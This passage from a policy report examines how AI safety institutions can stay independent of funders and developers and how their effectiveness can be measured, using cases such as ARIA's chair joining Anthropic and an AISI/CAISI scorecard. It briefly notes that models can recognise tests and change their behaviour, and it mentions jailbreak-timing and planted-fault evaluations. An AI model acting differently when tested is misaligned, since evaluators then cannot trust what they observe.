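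Exit terms matter even when every partner behaves well. The AI Safety Fund lost its independent manager when that organisation closed, and the companies' association was the obvious replacement. If the founders had named a second independent manager in advance, the fund could have stayed independent of the companies. Gifts of equipment need similar protection. Nvidia's pledge lasts five years and a British doctorate takes about four, so students who start in the pledge's second year might just finish before it ends, but those who start in the third won't. A supplier could promise to support any project already under way until its planned end.

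Fixed terms give members a regular chance to close a partnership that is no longer useful. Three to five years is probably long enough to hire staff and produce something, and a review a year before the end leaves time to plan for renewal or closure. The American research resource had a planned end to its pilot but no guaranteed funding afterwards. A pilot should therefore begin with a written test for success, such as the number of projects that could not have run elsewhere, and a budget that becomes available if it passes.

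## Keeping findings independent of those who pay or give access

A partner can keep every term of an agreement and still affect what researchers find, because people who depend on its money or access may adjust their work without being asked. If this goes far enough, it leads to capture, where a body meant to serve the public instead serves those who pay it or those it studies or oversees. Capture is hard to prove because it doesn't require bribery or even bad intentions.

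### How influence works without an order

A funder that pays for only some subjects can distort a field even if every study is honest. In 1986 the American tobacco companies' research council boasted of spending more than $130 million on independent research that had led to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how those in charge of the money, often lawyers, refused proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. They preferred to fund research on the basic science of cancer or on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this research was good, but it did not address the most important question, the dangers of smoking.

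Fear of losing access can affect what evaluators write even when no one has threatened to withdraw it, as METR's caution in drafting its report on OpenAI showed. Sponsors do sometimes retaliate. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

The hope of a later job affects how people do their current one. A government tester who would like to work for a developer may avoid quarrelling with its managers, even if the company has offered nothing. Ministers also move to AI companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives the example of Cédric O, France's former digital minister, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral.

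A shared outlook is the hardest influence to recognise, because people who have it simply think they agree. Officials tend to favour the views of people they know socially, see as similar to themselves or consider high-status. They also need technical help, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying it have a stake in the answer. But agreement alone isn't evidence of capture, since a tester and a developer may agree because both understand the model.

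A company or government that controls publication can also delay a report, cut it or change its tone. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". The Trump administration went further and stopped CAISI's reports altogether.

### What medicine can teach

The best measurements come from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and medical device studies with other studies for the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although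 the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Their estimate for harmful side effects was too uncertain to be useful.

These comparisons are not experiments, and companies may sponsor studies mainly of products they already expect to work, which would produce more good results without any bias. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched the study's own results less often when a company had paid. That explanation fits this finding less well, but the finding rests on only six papers.

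Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Reviewers using a standard checklist would therefore have missed the problem. The same could happen with an AI evaluation that is technically flawless but leaves out the most dangerous task.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare their funding, and that trials within a field are often similar enough to combine. Cochrane's reviewers could therefore draw on more than 8,000 trials. AI evaluations vary much more, so applying the 27% difference to them would be a guess. The Gujarat auditor trial gives better evidence of cause, but it concerned factories.

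### What studies of AI show

Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties among computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies at any point in their careers. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest possible figures, which assume that none or all of the professors with unknown funding had received company money.

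| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla included past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some tie to the industry. An expert panel with no such ties would therefore be difficult to find. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their study doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings. Ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than other AI professors, so the results don't suggest that companies singled them out. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intention to influence academics,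 but they believe the incentives distort research anyway.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines companies' influence on government. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not invite anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was that companies set the agenda by steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and selective release of information in 9.

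These counts measure what well-informed people worried about, not how often it happened. The interviewees saw a list of possible methods of influence, which may have prompted some answers. Most didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, and they feared weak rules or none more than rules designed to keep out competitors. Their answers predate the second Trump administration, so they may no longer describe Washington well.

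Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and identified 249 instances. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Journalists report conflicts more often than uneventful meetings, so the articles are more useful as a catalogue of methods of capture. Together, the studies give good reason to take precautions, but funders can't use them to estimate how much bias to expect from a particular grant.

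### The ARIA chair who joined Anthropic

Matt Clifford was the founding chair of ARIA, the British research agency behind Safeguarded AI, and had advised two prime ministers. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to be managed by recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

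Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out by pressure from senior MPs, while he presented the decision as his own. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

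The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered some of them on 18 September. McDonald (2026) said that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed in August that he would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and keep ARIA's information from it. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November, but required ARIA to report fortnightly on how it used these safeguards and barred it from agreeing partnerships with Anthropic in the meantime. He also ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest, but didn't say which conflicts would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

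There is a reasonable case for the government's approach. Few people understand both AI and public research funding, and officials assessed the conflict before it became public. None of the letters or reports accuses Clifford of favouring Anthropic. He argued that countries want real control over how AI develops, and that his job was to make Anthropic a partner in this.

The critics still had the better argument. Recusal suits a chair with shares in one small applicant, but AI affects too much of ARIA's work for its chair to keep recusing himself. Recusal also doesn't remove his inside knowledge. Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy, which campaigns for open government, told the Greek news site Dnews that inside knowledge of AI policy gives a company a huge advantage. Clifford's resignation from ARIA didn't remove that advantage, because he had left his Downing Street job only a year earlier.

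A similar case at Harvard attracted less attention. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, advised the university's largest faculty on AI and helped it get access to Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after the faculty announced that he was stepping down, Anthropic named him to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board and advises the company on AI's risks, so an independent-minded member could do a lot of good there. But Stubbs kept his seat on the faculty's AI committee, and he should step aside from any decision it makes about buying AI models.

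### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Charities can have the same kind of influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute, which was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Critics said this gave one donor's worries about future catastrophes too much weight against present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties with AI developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million, its main donor had invested in Anthropic, and one of its leaders was married to Anthropic's president.

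In December Politico wrote about RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND staff had helped with President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government.

Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied pushing its fellows towards any particular policy. RAND defended its independence and its practice of advising officials who ask for help. These replies address direct orders, but indirect influence was always more likely. A donor that chooses which programmes exist doesn't need to instruct the people in them, and a fellow may absorb colleagues' views without noticing.

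Some of the criticism was weaker. The reporting duties burden OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the claim that they help those companies, although strict rules can also hurt smaller rivals. A month after Politico's second article, RAND published its finding that chatbots hadn't significantly improved plans for a biological attack. That result didn't support alarm about AI, which suggests that RAND's researchers could still publish what they found. It can't show whether RAND would have studied other subjects with different funders.

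People who write about influence also have funders. Wei was a fellow at RAND when Wei and colleagues' study came out, and the study's definition of capture covers influence by industry but not by foundations. When Transformer mentioned an idea from a manager at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, it disclosed the connection in the next sentence. This is good practice, but readers should still look for other evidence when Transformer supports a policy that its funder also favours.

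### Choosing safeguards

Each safeguard deals with some kinds of influence and does little about others.

| Safeguard | What it costs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | More applications and reports | An outlook that all the funders share |
| A cap on any one funder's share | Money the institution must refuse | Dependence on access |
| A right to publish | Some partners share less | Self-censorship and the choice of questions |
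| Disclosure | Readers may dismiss sound work | The influence itself |
| Recusal | The person's expertise, often when it is most useful | What the person already knows |
| A waiting period before a job move | Pay during the wait, and some lost recruits | Hopes of a job afterwards |
| Access guaranteed in law | A long political effort, then enforcement | Pressure from funders and ministers |

Having several funders probably helps, but only to a limited extent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. This difference is a correlation, and 80% is still high. A minority funder can also have considerable influence. Toronto's Vector Institute got about a third of its money from industry when Abdalla and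 Abdalla wrote, and few directors could ignore the risk of losing that much.

A cap on each funder's share of a budget is hard to apply in a field with one dominant donor. Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million of the $554 million that 11 charitable funders gave to AI safety in 2025. If every recipient relied solely on these funders and took no more than 40% of its budget from any one of them, recipients could accept only about $103 million from Coefficient Giving alongside the other funders' $154 million. Almost $300 million would go unspent. It would be more practical for a new institution to start without a cap and lower its largest funder's share over five years. Until then, a year's spending in reserve would keep it running if an angry donor withdrew.

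The right to publish probably gives the most protection for the effort, because an institution can write it into its first agreement. Disclosure also takes little effort, but Abdalla and Abdalla think it only signals a problem, and would rather cut or severely limit financial ties with companies. A body that works from public information could realistically do that, but an institute that tests unreleased models can't avoid dealing with the companies that own them.

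Waiting periods would not cost AISI much money. If 20 researchers on £110,000 left for developers each year, and AISI paid them for six months before they started their new jobs, this would cost £1.1 million, less than 2% of its regular budget. The more serious risk is that people who plan a short "tour of duty" might never apply. A waiting period of a year therefore seems right for leaders who make decisions about companies, and perhaps three months for junior testers. All staff should also have to declare job talks with a company within a few days and immediately stop work that involves it, because the conflict of interest begins well before they sign a contract.

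A legal guarantee of access is the surest protection for an institute that criticises developers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reviews evidence on medical devices before they go on sale and can withdraw their authorisation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the FDA's accountability as strong, although the ratings are one author's judgement. Rost also warns that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests and changing their behaviour.

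*Law Proofing the Future* argues that hasty legislation can itself lead to capture, because lawmakers turn to large companies for advice. This is a good reason for legislators to pay for independent technical advice while they draft a law, but a weaker reason not to pass one, because the same companies have even more control when access is voluntary.

No safeguard in the table makes an institution study a question that its funders and suppliers would prefer to avoid. A director could set aside a tenth of the research budget for such questions and let outsiders with no ties to either group choose the questions. In an institute that spends £5 million a year on research, this would pay for two researchers at £200,000 each and £100,000 of compute.

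## Measuring whether an institution works

Asking questions that funders would rather avoid is useful only if somebody acts on the answers. A results chain, which traces the steps from an institution's resources to its effects, helps to show whether anyone does. Money and staff support research and tests, which produce reports and trained people. These may change decisions, and better decisions may reduce risk. The evidence gets weaker at each step, and many institutions stop measuring after counting their reports.

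### Indicators for each link

| Link | Usable indicator | Version that is easy to inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Cash promised for the next three years, and technical posts filled | Headline totals that include loans and credits |
| Access and tests | Share of leading models tested before release, and days allowed for each | Number of evaluations |
| Reports | Findings that another team reproduced or used | Reports published, downloads |
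| Trained people | Jobs two years later, compared with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place | Alumni working in the field |
| Changed decisions | A dated change to a product, law or plan, confirmed by whoever made it | Briefings, meetings and mentions |
| Reduced risk | Stand-ins, such as how long skilled attackers need to break a safeguard | Years without a disaster |

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows how a count can overstate an institution's success. One of the agency's objectives was to open funding calls for seven new programmes that had met its diversity targets during their development. It opened eight and reported that it had exceeded the target. But six of the eight met the gender target and only three met the geographical one, so at most three met the whole objective. ARIA deserves credit for publishing these figures, but they don't show whether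 the programmes were worth funding.

Even a good indicator must be compared with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the institution. Suppose an institute finds ten serious faults in a model and the developer fixes six of them. If other testers would have found four of those six before release, the institute's effect is two fixes. An evaluator can estimate this effect by asking the developer for a dated list of every fault that anyone reported.

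### Why reduced risk is so hard to observe

An institute that tries to prevent catastrophes can't prove its value by the absence of one. Suppose the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% and an excellent institute would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the institute and 95% with it. Someone who began with even odds that the institute worked should raise their estimate only to about 51% after those ten years. It would take almost 600 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1.

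A catastrophe wouldn't show whether an institute works either, because one could still happen even if the institute had halved the risk. Evaluators also can't observe what would have happened without the institute.

Evaluators therefore have to use indirect measures. One is the strength of safeguards, measured for example by how long AISI's testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Another is the number of near misses relative to the amount of AI use. This number can rise because companies report more honestly, so it is most useful once reporting has been compulsory for several years.

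A third proxy is the share of deliberately planted faults that a testing institute finds. A second institute could hide 20 faults in a model for the first to look for. If the first finds 14, its detection rate is 70%, although with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. But unlike a count of the institute's reports, this test measures its skill.

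Exercises can show whether a warning would reach the right person in time. A government could give its institute an invented finding on a Friday evening and record how many hours pass before a minister decides. An institute that prepares for rare emergencies should get credit for doing well in such exercises, even if no emergency has happened.

### SEMATECH and its members' research spending

Researchers have measured the middle of the chain better in other fields than in AI. In 1987, 14 American chip-makers that were losing ground to Japanese rivals set up a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The Defense Department paid almost half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. The American industry then recovered, and SEMATECH received part of the credit.

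Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, measured SEMATECH's effect on its members by comparing them with other American firms, using the accounts of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample covered only firms whose main business was semiconductors, so it included six of the 14 members. For each firm, they calculated research spending as a share of sales, then adjusted for the firm's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and industry-wide changes.

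Members cut their research spending by one to two percentage points of sales relative to the other firms. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. This gave a reduction of about $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending in the sample.

Irwin and Klenow thought this fall in spending probably reflected greater efficiency, though it may look like failure for a research consortium. If 14 companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, they could run one joint test instead, saving $130 million and learning just as much. Irwin and Klenow called this the "sharing" hypothesis. Under their rival "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH made its members pay for research that also helped their competitors, which would have raised spending. They argued that the sharing hypothesis did not justify public money, because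 companies have every reason to share costs without a subsidy.

Their other results were less clear. Members' profits rose relative to other firms', but the size of the rise depended on how it was measured, and the results for productivity were too imprecise to be useful. The dollar had also fallen, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, so SEMATECH alone doesn't explain the industry's recovery.

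Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, later reran the analysis and found serious mistakes. The published article had switched two sets of results. It also reported one estimate as a fall of about one percentage point when the correct figure was a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five years of data, but their estimates still varied a lot with the choice of firms and method. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

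They also rejected the argument about subsidies. Joint research can make a company's own follow-up projects more worthwhile, so sharing may raise or lower spending. An invention can also be worth more to society than its inventor earns from it, which may justify a subsidy even if rivals learn nothing. Flamm and Wang cite another study in which SEMATECH's technical announcements seemed to raise the share prices of some non-members. If SEMATECH benefited non-members, they were also a poor comparison group.

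The most convincing evidence of SEMATECH's value is that its member companies contributed more after public funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This shows that many of them found it useful, but not that it had needed public money in the first place.

An evaluator couldn't easily repeat this study on the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, even if they published their safety spending. Spending could fall because the companies duplicated less work or because they took less care, so an evaluator would need to know how many tests the companies ran as well as what the tests cost.

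SEMATECH's loss of its subsidy suggests a more practical test. A government could gradually withdraw its money from a service that mainly helps companies and see whether the companies pay for it instead. The same test would be unfair to AISI, because much of the benefit of its work goes to people who will never pay for it.

### The Johannesburg partnerships

At a United Nations summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg in 2002, governments, companies and charities began to announce voluntary partnerships in areas such as water and energy. The partnerships were supposed to help carry out what governments had agreed. Hundreds eventually registered with the UN.

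*Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) draws on a database of 330 such partnerships, of which about 38% were inactive or had no measurable output. Another 26% were active, but their activities had no direct connection with their stated goals. Only the remaining 36% were doing what they had promised, and their work had not necessarily produced the intended results, such as a better water supply.

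Pattberg and Widerberg set out nine conditions for a partnership's success. Six are largely within the partnership's control: leadership, the right partners, clear goals, steady funding, professional management and regular monitoring. The other three are a supportive political setting, a problem that suits a partnership, and someone to oversee partnerships as a group. WRI's *How Multistakeholder Partnerships Can Accelerate the UN Sustainable Development Goals* uses 14 factors in its research on 41 partnerships. Such lists help when designing a partnership, but they can't replace a check on results, because a well-led partnership with clear goals can still achieve nothing.

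This method would be easy to apply to AI because it relies mainly on public records. A researcher could list every AI partnership announced since the Bletchley summit in 2023 and check, two years after each announcement, whether the partnership had staff, a budget and at least one output related to its stated goal. Someone with clearance would have to check security work that leaves no public record. The 38% is not a forecast for AI, since AI partnerships are fewer and some have much more money, but it is a good reason for a minister to wait before calling a newly announced partnership an achievement.

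### Public medical research and private patents

Research funders are also hard to evaluate, because they try to support promising subjects, which might have produced inventions without their help. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this problem by studying how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants.

At the NIH, each panel of scientists scores applications from one scientific field. Separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, fund the grants. An institute typically ranks its applications by how well each one scored relative to others reviewed by the same panel, then funds them in order until the money runs out. An application near the cut-off can therefore succeed or fail partly because of what else its panel reviewed. As a result, some areas of research received more money than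 others by luck.

Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that happened to get more funding with areas that happened to get less. They linked grants to the papers they produced, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more company patents. Roughly half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so an evaluation limited to the intended disease would have missed much of the effect.

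AI funders can use this method, but they can't assume the same result applies to them. If AISI kept the panel's scores from the Alignment Project, a researcher could compare teams just above the cut-off with teams just below it. There might be only ten teams on each side, so the study would need data from several rounds or several funders to be useful.

Patents would be a poor measure of an institution's work on AI safety. A company can patent a method that makes AI more dangerous, while researchers often give safety tools away. A better measure would be whether a developer uses a method the institution funded, as confirmed by the safety documents the developer publishes with a model. It would also help to ask independent testers whether the method made the model safer.

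### Existing assessments of AI institutions

Assessments of AI institutions are much less developed than these three studies. Rost rated AISI on six criteria from political theory and found it "adequate" on accountability and on leaving decisions at the right level of government. Rost found it "strained" on legitimacy, resilience and giving affected people a way to challenge decisions, and "failing" on corrigibility, which here means the power to correct or stop an AI system.

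The failing grade is accurate, since AISI can't block a model's release. But it measures the powers that ministers gave AISI, not how well AISI uses them, so even a perfectly run AISI would receive the same grade. A badly run institute with legal powers might do better. Rost says that independent raters should repeat the exercise.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades whole countries on 22 indicators. The grades are based on 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, answered from public information up to the end of August 2026. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and only five for controlling how companies deploy AI.

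It is sensible that the method gives a country no credit for enforcing a rule until there is a record of enforcement, and that the conference publishes no overall ranking. But enforcement is an imperfect sign of success. A country gets the top grade for its laws only if its authorities have issued a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific AI product. A country whose developers obeyed the law from the start might therefore score lower than one whose developers broke it.

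The assessment isn't fully independent either. China was one of the countries assessed, the writing group included the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The grades measure only whether arrangements exist and whether anyone uses them, not whether they have made AI safer.

No published assessment of an AI institution seems both to be independent and to compare outcomes with what would have happened without the institution. Rost has no apparent connection with AISI but doesn't measure outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic are AISI's partners, so their accounts aren't independent. Transformer's comparison of system cards came closest but didn't establish whether someone else would have found the same faults.

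### A scorecard for AISI and CAISI

The scorecard below uses facts from earlier sections. Two points mean strong public evidence of good performance, one means mixed or partial evidence, and zero means no public evidence or clear signs of failure. Neither institute is scored on reducing risk, because nobody has measured its effect on risk.

| Link | AISI | Score | CAISI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
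| Money and staff | Regular budget planned to 2030, and more than 100 technical staff | 2 | Strong technical staff, but a small yearly budget and an acting director | 1 |
| Access and tests | Tested GPT-6 Astra before release but missed Mythos 5.1 | 1 | Agreements with five developers, but no public list of the models tested | 1 |
| Reports | Publishes regularly, sometimes within days of a model's announcement | 2 | Public assessments stopped in June 2026 | 0 |
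| Changes by developers | System cards in 2026 credited it with several discoveries | 2 | Found two flaws that OpenAI fixed in 2025, but the same system cards credited it with none | 1 |
| Changes by government | Burnham set up a cabinet committee after its letter | 1 | Had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models | 0 |
| **Total out of 10** | | **8** | | **3** |

AISI gets only one point for its effect on government because its warning suited Burnham's existing plans.

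CAISI may deserve a higher total. It would score seven if its classified work has given it excellent access, led developers to fix serious faults and changed government decisions. A few legislators or auditors with security clearances could examine that work and publish a score without revealing the findings.

The totals also leave out AISI's much larger budget. This doesn't mean CAISI is better value, because a point for filling posts matters less than a point for making a model safer. The individual rows are more useful than the totals, and suggest that AISI most needs secure access to models, while CAISI most needs the right to publish and a permanent director.

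### Reviewing, redesigning and closing an institution

An institution should agree on its review dates before it opens, when nobody yet knows whom the results will embarrass. The following schedule would suit a technical institute or a large university centre.

| When | What to examine | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | The decisions it hopes to improve, the present state of those decisions and what would count as failure | Founders and funders, in a public document |
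| Every quarter | Empty posts, late reports and refusals of access | The board |
| Every year | What happened to ten findings chosen at random | An outsider chosen by the board |
| Third year | Interviews with users, a test with planted faults and the cost of alternatives | Reviewers appointed by the legislature or national auditor |
| Fifth year | A comparison with what would have happened without it | The same reviewers, before the funder decides on renewal |

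Choosing the ten findings at random matters because directors prefer to talk about their successes. If developers or officials acted on only two of the ten, the reviewer should ask whether the other eight were wrong, unimportant or ignored.

Reviews can be inexpensive. One per cent of AISI's regular budget, £600,000 a year, would pay for three full-time reviewers at £200,000 each. Small think tanks couldn't spare that much, but several could share a reviewer and pay for a full study every five years. ARIA introduced yearly evaluations of its programmes in 2025–26 and uses them to guide later investment. A funder could do the same, but should have outsiders check a sample of the results.

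If an institution is failing at one step, the funder should usually redesign it instead of closing it. If officials ignore an institute's good findings, it needs a better route to decision-makers. An institute that can't get unreleased models needs a legal right of access or a new programme of work on open models. One that can't fill its posts may need different pay rules or more outside contractors. The funder should say in advance what improvement it expects and allow about a year for the change to work.

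Closing an institution is reasonable when two independent reviews in a row find no important decision that it improved, and another body could take over whatever remains useful. A single failed project doesn't justify closure, because an institution that never fails is probably avoiding difficult questions. An emergency team with no emergencies to handle should face closure only if it does badly in exercises.

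Reviewers also have to work out who caused the failure. Otherwise, a government could cut an institute's budget, block its reports and then close it for having no influence. If the government caused the weak results, reviewers should say so and recommend protecting the institute from further interference. On the public evidence, this is the case with CAISI, and closing it would remove technical staff the United States would struggle to replace.

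When closure is the right choice, the institution should give staff at least six months' notice and pass its test tools, data and unfinished work to a named successor. It should return or securely delete any unreleased models. It should also publish an account of what went wrong, written partly by people who have already left and don't need a reference from its director.
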